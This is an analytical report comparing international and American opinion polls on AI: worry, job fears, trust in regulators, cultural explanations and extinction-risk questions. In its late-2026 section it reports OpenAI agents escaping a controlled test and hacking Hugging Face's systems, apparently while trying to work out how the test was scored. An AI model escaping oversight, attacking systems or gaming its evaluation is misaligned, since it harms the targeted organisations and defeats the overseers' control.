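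| Region | Pew Research Center | Gallup | Ipsos or Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | US: 71% expect fewer jobs, 52% mainly concerned | US: negative feelings lead. Canada: among the seven most concerned | US and Canada most negative (Public First) |
| Europe | Concern up in Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Hungary | Britain, Ireland, Malta and the Netherlands among the seven most concerned | Britain: 62% nervous, 29% excited (Ipsos). France, Britain and Germany next most negative (Public First) |
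| Australia and New Zealand | Australia: 76% expect fewer jobs | New Zealand: among the seven most concerned | Both in Ipsos' anxious group |
| East Asia | South Korea: 76% expect fewer jobs, 18% mainly concerned | China: 93% expect better daily lives | Japan: 31% nervous, 47% excited (Ipsos) |
| South-East Asia | Singapore: 46% expect fewer jobs | Vietnam: 91% expect better daily lives. Singapore: 83% | Vietnam second most positive (Public First) |
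| South Asia | Bangladesh: 4% have heard a lot about AI | Bangladesh: among the least hopeful | India third most positive (Public First) |
| Middle East and North Africa | Israel: more people mainly excited than mainly concerned | Egypt and Palestine: negative feelings lead. Israel: 69% expect better daily lives | Not in Public First's poll |
| Latin America | Colombia: 13% expect a wider gap between rich and poor | Positive views lead in Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico | Brazil fourth most positive (Public First) |
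| Sub-Saharan Africa | Kenya and Nigeria: job-loss fears less common | Nigeria: over two-thirds expect better daily lives. Malawi: 12% have heard of AI | Nigeria most positive (Public First) |

Brazil's results vary the most from one survey to another. About half of Brazilians told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in the United States and Italy, but Brazilians are among the optimists in the Gallup and Public First polls. In the 2019 baseline, Latin America was also the most pessimistic of the three regions compared above. Whether Brazil fits the picture of an optimistic "Global South" therefore depends on which survey questions are used.

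The East Asian countries differ too widely for a regional average to mean much. Chinese respondents are the most hopeful in Gallup's survey, South Koreans expect large job losses without much alarm, and the Japanese are calm but not very excited.

### How high AI ranks among other problems

All these figures measure what people think of AI when a pollster raises the subject. Public First also tried to measure how much AI concerns people relative to other issues. In its poll of more than 18,000 people, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and great-power rivalry, according to Zhang and Johnson.

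This is compatible with Gallup's open questions, where few people mention AI, because the two methods measure different things. People who pick several concerns from a list that includes AI only have to recognise it, whereas people asked an open question about the most important problem can give only one answer and have to think of it themselves. The phrase "the next five years" also makes people more likely to choose a new technology over familiar troubles, because they expect the technology to grow.

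The figure of one third is therefore best read as an upper estimate of AI's salience in these 15 countries. It still shows that many people regard AI as a serious public issue when they see it beside war and inflation, not just when a survey asks about AI alone. British and American polls from the second half of 2026 offer better evidence on whether this affects how they vote.

### Loss of control and extinction

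Zhang and Johnson list loss of human control over advanced AI among the most common fears in the Public First poll, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. This is the clearest sign in any of these international surveys that the fear exists outside the English-speaking countries. But the article gives no percentage for this fear and no results by country, so readers can't tell whether Nigerians fear losing control less than Canadians do.

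The Pew, Gallup and Ipsos surveys offer even less, because none included a question about whether AI might escape human control or cause human extinction. Pew asked about jobs, inequality, feelings about AI in daily life, awareness and trust in regulators. Gallup asked about awareness, use, emotions, expected effects and trust. Ipsos' questions on nervousness and excitement were about products and services. Polls that do mention extinction mostly cover a single country, usually the United States or Britain.

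The common claim that Westerners worry more about AI is well supported for general worry and for job losses in the countries surveyed, but there is hardly any comparable evidence across countries on existential risk. We can't assume that people who are cheerful about AI in daily life also think it is safe. South Koreans have high expectations of job loss but low general concern, and the South African in Gallup's trial interviews was proud of ChatGPT but feared it would kill people. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers educated in Asia did not give lower estimates of existential risk.

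For a usable comparison, pollsters would need to ask the same questions in perhaps 20 countries, including China and India. They would need to describe the scenario without the words "robot" or "Terminator", ask separately how likely and how worrying people found it, and let people say they had never thought about it.

### Trust in those who would regulate AI

Pew Research Center (2026) also asked people in 12 of the countries it surveyed how much they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU, based on interviews with 13,696 adults. In 2025 the order was reversed, with the EU first and China last.

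Pew asked the question in entirely different countries in 2025 and 2026, so the apparent turn to China could have appeared without opinion changing anywhere. The 2025 survey covered 25 countries, many of them in Europe, where people could rate the EU, a body their own country belongs to. The 12 places surveyed in 2026 were Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None is in the EU, most are middle-income, and people in middle-income countries generally view China more favourably.

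China was trusted more than the United States or the EU in only five of the 12 places, all in Asia or the Middle East. Singaporeans trusted China and the EU most, while Filipinos trusted the United States most. In Ghana, Peru and Colombia, people trusted the United States and China about equally.

These answers probably reflect what people think of a country more than what they know about its AI rules. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. People's trust in their own country may not reflect knowledge of its rules either. About eight in ten Bangladeshis trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, though Search Engine Journal reports that only 4% had heard or read a lot about AI. In Chile, Colombia and Peru, roughly four in ten or fewer trusted their own country to regulate it effectively.

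In 2025, Pew Research Center found Americans almost evenly divided over whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. Trust was higher among Republicans and Republican leaners (54%) than among Democrats and Democratic leaners (36%). Donald Trump was president, so some of this trust may have been trust in him.

Gallup asked separately whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. People can be hopeful about AI and still doubt its accuracy. In Ireland, the Netherlands, Canada, Britain and the United States, half or fewer of those who use AI every day trust it to be accurate.

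### Which answers came before July

The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, and several other incidents became known in the following weeks. Pew had finished all the 2026 interviews reported here before then. Its fieldwork outside the United States ended on 13 May, and its later American survey ended on 28 June. Public First's interviews were also earlier, since GZERO Media (2026) published the results on 22 June. Public First's respondents who said they feared losing control of AI could have been influenced by earlier news, arguments and films, but not by the Hugging Face attack.

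It is unclear how many respondents to the other two surveys had heard about the July incidents. Gallup published its results on 22 September, but neither Cave nor Crónica gives interview dates, and nor does Ipsos' account of the British results. Differences between these surveys and Pew's could therefore reflect the news as well as question wording.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests the news affected opinion in Asia too. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, told Cave that concern was growing in Singapore as reports of AI agents "going rogue" spread, but that he still saw mostly excitement in Vietnam.

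## Why some countries worry more than others

Pollsters broadly agree on which countries worry most about AI, but they did not design their surveys to explain why. Several explanations fit the general pattern, but each fits some countries poorly.

### Income and exposed jobs

National income seems to explain what people expect AI to do to the economy better than how they feel about AI. A popular explanation for why worry differs between countries is that people in rich countries may have more to lose from AI, and people in poor ones more to gain. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that expectations of job losses and of a wider gap between rich and poor generally rise with GDP per person. Concern and excitement about AI in daily life follow GDP much less closely.

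*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of eight countries, found that people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI's effects even before ChatGPT. Economics Observatory compares a later Ipsos poll with GDP per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway were among the most cautious. Singapore is the clear exception, both rich and strongly optimistic.

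A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, summarised by Economics Observatory, also found that workers in more developed countries were less hopeful about AI's economic impact. The researchers suggest three reasons, all hard to test. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills, while people in richer ones may see it as competition for skills they already have. Workers in richer countries may also know more about information technology and its dangers. And generative AI does service work, which is more common in rich countries, whereas earlier automation mainly affected factories.

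Rich service economies differ widely in how much they worry about AI, which suggests that jobs being exposed to AI is not the main cause. In August 2025 YouGov asked people in nine Western countries about AI's effect so far on job security. The share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones was −56 in Britain, but +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Denmark also doesn't fit the job-exposure explanation. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four countries, put Danes' expectations of AI's effect on the economy at +24. In each of YouGov's nine countries, most people in work (67% to 80%) were also not worried about their current job.

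Inequality may matter as well as income. Shoss and Ciarlante used the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, and found that people in more unequal countries were more likely to see AI and robots as a threat to jobs in general. That would fit the United States better than Italy and Spain, which are both fairly unequal by West European standards.

A pattern among countries also may not hold among the people in them. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) surveyed 1,015 international students from 48 countries about AI in the workplace, including systems that read workers' emotions. Students from poorer regions tended to be less concerned about AI managers, but students with higher incomes were more positive about the technology. The income result is the opposite of what we would expect if having money made people wary.

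Age could explain a little of the gap, because poorer countries have younger populations. Economics Observatory reports that in 2025, 31% of young British adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of those aged 50 and over. If another country's age groups gave the same answers, but it had 30 percentage points more young adults and 30 points fewer older ones, its overall figure would be only 4.5 points lower. By comparison, the gap between the United States (50%) and South Korea (16%, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*) was 34 points.

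The findings in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* fit the income explanation least well. The polling company surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025, and asked how serious a global problem the dangers of AI were. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults surveyed, 40% in both India and the United States said "very serious", as did 39% in both Indonesia and South Africa and 34% in Kenya, compared with 18% in Sweden, 16% in the Netherlands and 12% in Japan. Young Kenyans who answer online surveys are probably better off than most Kenyans, but they are unlikely to be richer than young Swedes.

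### Awareness, and why correlations can't settle the matter

Awareness could explain why rich countries worry more, because people who have heard more about AI have had more chances to hear about its dangers. In Pew's median middle-income country, 28% of adults had heard nothing about AI, compared with 9% in the median high-income country. Within countries, though, people who understand AI better often tend to be more optimistic about it. Hearing a lot about AI is not the same as understanding it, and may only mean seeing more alarming headlines.

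Awareness also rises with GDP, which makes the two explanations very hard to separate. Take four invented countries:

| Country | Income per person | Have heard a lot about AI | Worried about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 20% | 25% |
| B | $20,000 | 30% | 35% |
| C | $30,000 | 40% | 45% |
| D | $40,000 | 50% | 55% |

One researcher concludes that every extra $10,000 of income adds 10 points of worry. Another concludes that every 10 points of awareness add 10 points of worry, and a third attributes half the increase to income and half to awareness. All three explanations fit the table perfectly, but they lead to different predictions if a news campaign in country A raised awareness to 50% while incomes stayed the same. Worry would stay at 25% according to the first researcher, rise to 55% according to the second, and rise to 40% according to the third. Choosing between them would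 require data from a rich country where few people had heard of AI, or a poor one where most had.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares senior professionals' salaries in 37 countries with the share of people who think AI's benefits exceed its risks. That share tends to be lower where salaries are higher. The correlation is −0.44, so salaries account for about 19% of the variation in optimism. Only a few countries depart far from this pattern, but the result can depend heavily on them. The link remains significant after allowing for how many people have degrees, which makes education a less likely explanation. But salaries are also correlated with awareness of AI, age, office work and internet access, and 37 countries are too few to separate all of these.

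Changes over time are more informative. Concern rose noticeably in Sweden between 2025 and 2026, and the country can't have become much richer in a year. Greater awareness of AI could have played a part, since Pew found that the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose in seven high-income and four middle-income countries. But many other things also changed that year.

### Trust in government and use of AI

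People may worry less about AI if they expect their government to keep it under control, though some countries don't fit this pattern. South-East Asia fits it well. Stanford HAI describes people there as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, and reports lower expectations and more scepticism in North America and Europe. But most Bangladeshis also trust their country to regulate AI, and Bangladeshis are among the least hopeful people in Gallup's survey. Colombians feel more positive than negative about AI, though few of them trust their country to regulate it.

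The evidence about individuals is better. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted their government more also trusted AI more, even after the researchers controlled for other attitudes and personal characteristics. The same was true of trust in university scientists and in other people generally. So part of the link between trust in government and trust in AI may come from a trusting outlook rather than from confidence in regulators.

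Trust in government can't explain why the Japanese are calmer about AI than the British, because only about a quarter of people in each country report high trust in their national government. Fear of AI was more closely linked to distrust of it in Britain than in Japan. In Japan, people who thought AI would replace their job trusted it more than others did, which nobody had predicted. There was no such link in Britain.

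Differences in use might also explain differences in worry, because familiarity might reduce fear. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. According to a commentary in Social Europe, 65% of Spaniards used an AI chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons. Spaniards are also among the most positive in YouGov's poll. Singapore fits this pattern too, since Economics Observatory cites Microsoft estimates that over 60% of people there use AI. But the same estimates put Denmark below 30%, lower than Britain's roughly 35%, although Danes are much more positive than Britons.

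Where people who use AI more also worry about it less, they may use it because they already like it. Among Americans, the difference in worry is also modest. About two-thirds of daily users told Gallup they were worried, not much below the share among people who had never tried AI.

### The English-speaking pattern

In YouGov's nine-country poll, people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States are consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Between 25% and 28% of people in the four English-speaking countries thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. If the order were random, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of these four countries taking the bottom four places, as they did. However, they share news, politics and family ties, so they are not really independent cases.

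YouGov asked about AI's effects in 17 areas, not just jobs, and found people in English-speaking countries generally more negative than those elsewhere. On creative culture, for example, Britain's net score was −25 and Spain's +30. The two groups of countries largely agree about the risk to people's current jobs. But 40% to 49% of those aged 18 to 29 in the English-speaking countries were worried about their future careers, compared with 23% to 38% in the others.

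Mandate found a similar divide. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in the seven continental countries. The Social Europe commentary suggests that continental Europe has so far escaped the fight over data centres and the wave of job losses attributed to AI, and that it isn't leading the race to build the most advanced systems. Data centres probably do matter in the United States, where 63% would see one next door as bad news. But Canada and Australia aren't leading that race either, and people there are as negative as Britons in YouGov's poll.

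The commentary also argues that many Europeans haven't made up their minds. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. But in YouGov's poll, the neutral share was 33% to 40% in all nine countries, so people in the English-speaking ones were not unusually decided. The difference was in which way the other respondents leaned. In Spain 37% were positive and 21% negative, while in Britain and the United States 25% were positive and 38% to 39% negative.

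Shared news and politics are a more promising explanation. Among left-leaning voters in Britain and the United States, as many as 57% told Mandate that AI was harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. A story in an American newspaper can reach readers in Sydney or Toronto the same day without translation. GlobeScan's results partly support this explanation. English is widely used in public life in five of the six countries where young people were most likely to call AI's dangers very serious: India, the United States, South Africa, Kenya and Australia. But the sixth is Indonesia, and Canada and Nigeria, where English is also widely used, rank well below these six. A proper test would need data on what people read and in which language.

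Warnings of extinction do not obviously explain why some countries worry more about AI than others. When YouGov asked people in the nine countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 53% to 65% chose nuclear war and only 9% to 16% chose robots or AI.

### Astro Boy and the Terminator

The cultural explanation is that people learn to fear or welcome intelligent machines from the stories they grow up with, depending on whether the robots in them rebel or help. Japan is the standard example of a country whose stories feature helpful robots.

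Many Western stories since *R.U.R.* have shown robots in revolt, but Japan's most famous robot, Astro Boy, is a hero (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008, *Does Japan really have robot mania?*). In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy* (1951–1981), an inventor builds a robot boy to replace his son and then rejects him. A kinder professor guides the robot, who fights crime and injustice. In other popular series, a boy detective directs a giant robot by remote control, or a young pilot wears one as armour. Japan's tradition of likeable machines goes back to the early Edo period, about 400 years ago, when clockwork dolls that served tea and shot arrows began to amaze audiences.

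Religion may be part of the reason. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit trees and other objects, so a robot with a spirit would not seem strange. Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent soul, which gives them less reason to separate people from machines. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots could attain Buddha-nature. Makoto Nishimura, who built an early Japanese robot, wrote in 1928 that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren". Christians, Jews and Muslims, by contrast, may see a machine in human form as an attempt to take God's place.

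Unlike a taste for particular comics, this account explains why a human-like machine might threaten a Western reader's sense of being special but might not trouble a Japanese reader. It also fits the Ipsos results, in which far fewer Japanese than Britons say AI products make them nervous.

China has its own stories about lifelike machines. In the *Liezi*, an old Daoist text, the craftsman Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that sings and dances. When it flirts with the royal concubines, the king wants to execute Yan Shi, who quickly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and glue. The danger comes from mistaking a machine for a man, and in the end the king is delighted and admires the craftsman.

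Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. In earlier work on mostly English-language stories, they paired each common hope about AI with a fear. The hope of a life of ease comes with the fear of becoming obsolete, and the hope of power over others comes with the fear of an uprising. Their work shows that the uprising plot is one tradition among several, but the content of these stories doesn't show what their audiences believe.

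The contrast between East and West is also less clear-cut than it sounds. MacDorman and colleagues point out that the friendly Japanese stories show unease about men who want to dominate the beings they create. China's official safety framework describes AI that seizes control from people. Of the eight nationalities in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, South Koreans were the most worried about AI's effect on personal relationships, with 61% expecting AI to weaken them.

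In a 2024 comparison of Germany and China, German wariness of AI had more to do with unfair treatment than with a robot uprising. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* reports that German participants thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity or regard people as a threat, even though most Germans know the Terminator. They differed sharply from Chinese participants on everyday matters, expecting AI to favour certain groups and to influence decisions on loans and jobs, all of which the Chinese participants thought unlikely.

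### Testing the Japanese stereotype

In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) tested the idea that people in Japan love robots. They gave a 14-item questionnaire to 467 people from seven countries. About half came from universities and similar institutions, and half from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The questionnaire measured negative attitudes toward robots on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more hostility.

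| Country | People | From Aibo groups | Interacting with robots | Robots' social influence | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
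| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Americans, whose country produced the Terminator films, were the least hostile on the first two measures. The Japanese were the most hostile only on the measure about emotions, which included whether they would feel uneasy if robots really had feelings. Even on that measure, they differed significantly only from the Germans.

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese are concerned about robots' impact on society. That goes too far in the other direction, because the Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans on that measure. The averages may also make Japan and the United States look more positive than they are, because Aibo fans, who were more positive than others, made up more of the Japanese and American samples than of the German one. The Mexican result is based on 21 people.

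MacDorman and colleagues avoided fan groups by emailing random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. They got answers from 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan. Because 95% of the Japanese participants were men, the fairest comparison is between men. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. The Japanese also felt slightly warmer towards robots, but both groups preferred people.

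The researchers also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words. Participants press one key for both robots and weapons in one round, and one key for both humans and weapons in another. If they are faster in the first round, they probably associate robots with weapons more closely. Both groups showed this pattern, the Americans more strongly. In a similar test with pleasant and unpleasant words, both groups associated people more closely with the pleasant ones, by the same margin.

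Of the results, the stronger American link between robots and weapons best fits the cultural account. Films could have produced this link, but MacDorman and colleagues also mention that the United States has spent more on military robots, while Japan has invested heavily in social ones. When asked directly, both groups said people were more threatening than robots, and the Americans felt this more strongly.

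This study also comes closest to measuring the effect of films in more than one country. Participants said how many times in the past year they had watched robot-related programmes or films. Japanese men averaged 3.1 and American men 2.1, where the highest possible answer was "5 or more". MacDorman and colleagues combined these answers with others about robot-related reading and events, physical contact with robots, and building robots. The combined score correlated with a preference for robots at 0.15 in Japan and 0.13 in the United States, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in that preference in each country. It can't show the effect of films alone, or whether *Astro Boy* and *The Terminator* have different effects.

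*Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots* (Haring, Mougenot and colleagues, 2014) also looked at media exposure to robots in Japan and Europe. The Japanese participants had seen more of robots in the media but were no more positive about them. Both studies concern robots rather than AI software. No published study seems to have compared the films people in several countries have watched with their views on AI.

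*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* reports two more recent experiments with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants. The Japanese gave more positive answers about robots when asked directly, but their implicit associations did not differ from those of the Dutch.

These tests support the stereotype only in part. Japanese respondents express slightly more warmth towards robots than respondents in some Western countries, but not all, and the tests don't show why. Japanese roboticists often named Shinto as a reason for their country's acceptance of robots, but none of those interviewed admitted to holding such beliefs themselves. Employment practices offer a simpler explanation. MacDorman and colleagues note that Japanese companies tended to retrain workers when they brought in robots, while American companies more often dismissed them. *Cognitive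 impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites a study in which Japanese participants feared losing their jobs to AI less than Swedish participants did, and suggests the same reason.

### When the survey itself makes the difference

Some of the gap between countries may come from how pollsters find people. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), commissioned by Google. In the United States it used a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses. Elsewhere it used ordinary online panels and river sampling (inviting people while they browse the web). People who volunteer for these surveys may like technology more than their neighbours, so the method alone could make Americans look gloomier. It can't explain the whole difference between rich and poor countries, because Pew, which doesn't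 rely on volunteers, also found more fear of job losses in rich ones.

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and they may be more common in some countries than in others. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares countries by the share of people who agree with eight statements about AI. More than 80% in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore agree that AI will profoundly change their lives in the next three to five years. If 20% of people in a country agreed with everything and the rest split evenly on each statement, 60% would agree that AI excites them and 60% would agree that it makes them nervous. A newspaper could then describe the country as unusually excited or unusually nervous, depending on which figure it used.

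Subtracting one answer from the other removes most of this effect. In the Ipsos survey on AI products, excitement minus nervousness is −33 in Britain and +16 in Japan, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the difference. But that habit could explain Egypt's results in an employee survey by the payroll company ADP. According to HR Leader's *AI fears and optimism coexist in engaged markets, global survey finds*, Egypt had both the largest share of workers who strongly agreed that AI would help them in their jobs (36%) and the largest share who feared it would replace them (22%).

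But people can also be genuinely both optimistic and worried about AI. In *What is Work For?*, Indian workers were optimistic about AI, yet 27% named automation by AI as the single greatest threat to their careers. They had to choose one threat, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements would not have produced that answer.

The last doubt is that people may hide their worries in countries where criticizing official policy can be risky. The Chinese government promotes AI heavily, and a respondent who can't be sure who will see the answers may prefer to sound hopeful. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "AI will mostly harm our country", and ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the extra statement, but nobody has had to say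 so openly. None of the international surveys discussed here appears to have used this method for AI.

Respondents' caution alone is unlikely to explain China's optimism. Even if a quarter of the 93% who gave Gallup a positive answer about AI's effects on China were hiding a negative view, about 70% would still be positive, roughly twice the American figure. In GlobeScan's poll, young people in Italy and Japan, who can criticise AI freely, were about as unlikely as young Chinese to call its dangers very serious. Censorship could also affect people's actual views. If Chinese news reports leave out AI's failures, readers may worry less, and a list experiment would not detect that effect because they would be answering honestly.

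## Extinction fears and political priorities in the second half of 2026

Pew and Public First had finished their international surveys before AI risk became a national argument in the United States. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to figure out how the test was scored.

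*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another scientist there, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it.

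President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. He also began calling the technology "super intelligence", and at the end of the month six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Trump was therefore promising to lead the world in the technology Sanders wanted to ban, and using almost the same name for it. None of the polls from that autumn tested whether the new name made people more hopeful or more afraid.

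### From 27% to 73%

Three American polls from the following weeks asked about the end of humanity. Quinnipiac University published the first on 30 September, with a headline figure of 73%. It had questioned 1,202 people, according to a Turkish press report, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and its headline figure was 63%. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from a probability panel between 9 and 13 October, and their headline figure was 33%.

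The table adds four earlier polls: one from Yahoo and YouGov, the poll of registered voters that Jain described, and two YouGov polls reported by MarketingProfs and YouGov.

| Poll | Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico | September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
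| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Whether AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | November–December 2024 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Whether AI will make humanity extinct | 27% of voters said likely |

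Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, Politico that the risk is moderate, ABC that the risk isn't high, and Yahoo that destruction is unlikely. She would be part of the alarmed majority in the first two polls and among the unalarmed in the other two.

Most of the gap between the three autumn polls comes from people who were moderately worried. Roughly a third of Americans gave a strong answer in each poll, though the polls asked about different things and may not have captured the same people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%. ABC's figure was 33%. Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% also includes the 35% who were somewhat concerned, and Politico's 63% includes the 26% who saw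 a moderate risk.

Undecided respondents account for some of the remaining gap between the Politico and Quinnipiac polls. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian news article, reports that 15% could not answer Politico's question, whereas only 2% gave Quinnipiac no opinion. Excluding the undecided raises Politico's figure from 63% to 74%. People may find it easier to say how they feel about a catastrophe than to estimate its likelihood.

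The verbs in the survey questions matter too. Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially" threaten survival, which is true of almost anything. YouGov asked about a technology that "will" end the human race, a much stronger claim, and got 41% without mentioning AI. The surveys were six months apart, so some of the difference between them may be a real change in opinion.

The 26-point gap between the Yahoo and Jain polls is harder to explain, because both asked what was likely. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than extinction and could include the collapse of civilisation, and Jain's respondents were all registered voters. The lower, later figure therefore does not show that fear fell.

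The share of people naming AI drops furthest when they have to choose among dangers. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, and 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for world war and 62% for an act of God. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), American citizens could pick up to three causes and most often chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). YouGov asked this question in nine countries in August 2025, and no more than 16% picked robots or AI in any of them.

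The press often reported estimates of risk as fear. In Landymore's headline, most Americans are "terrified", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* also presents Politico's result as fear. Politico had asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it.

### Who would do the harm, and what people want done

People can worry about human survival without worrying about rogue machines. Two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% were presumably thinking of terrorists or hostile governments, and a more reliable way to shut down AI systems would not protect anyone from those.

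CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because CBS didn't ask people to compare this worry with anything else.

When ABC asked about other dangers, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of greater inequality. Twice as many people saw a high risk of large job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. But respondents rated the likelihood of each danger separately, so the results don't show which one they want the government to deal with first.

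*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll in which the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked adults how important various government goals were. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

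A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, yet most want the government to treat human control of AI as a priority, partly because control can fail in ways that kill nobody. People may also want precautions against a danger they think fairly unlikely, as Price argues about disasters.

Support for slowing AI down also depends on the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have accepted a milder option. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

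### What changed when pollsters repeated a question

Most of the extinction questions were new, so these results do not show that the summer's events frightened anyone. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. The best evidence comes from the few questions that pollsters asked both before and after July.

Quinnipiac asked Americans in March and September whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, while the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. The Hugging Face attack, the resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls, but none of them noticeably changed the responses.

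In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 47% told Reuters and Ipsos in August 2025 that AI was bad for humanity, but that was a different question, so the two figures don't show that opinion has improved.

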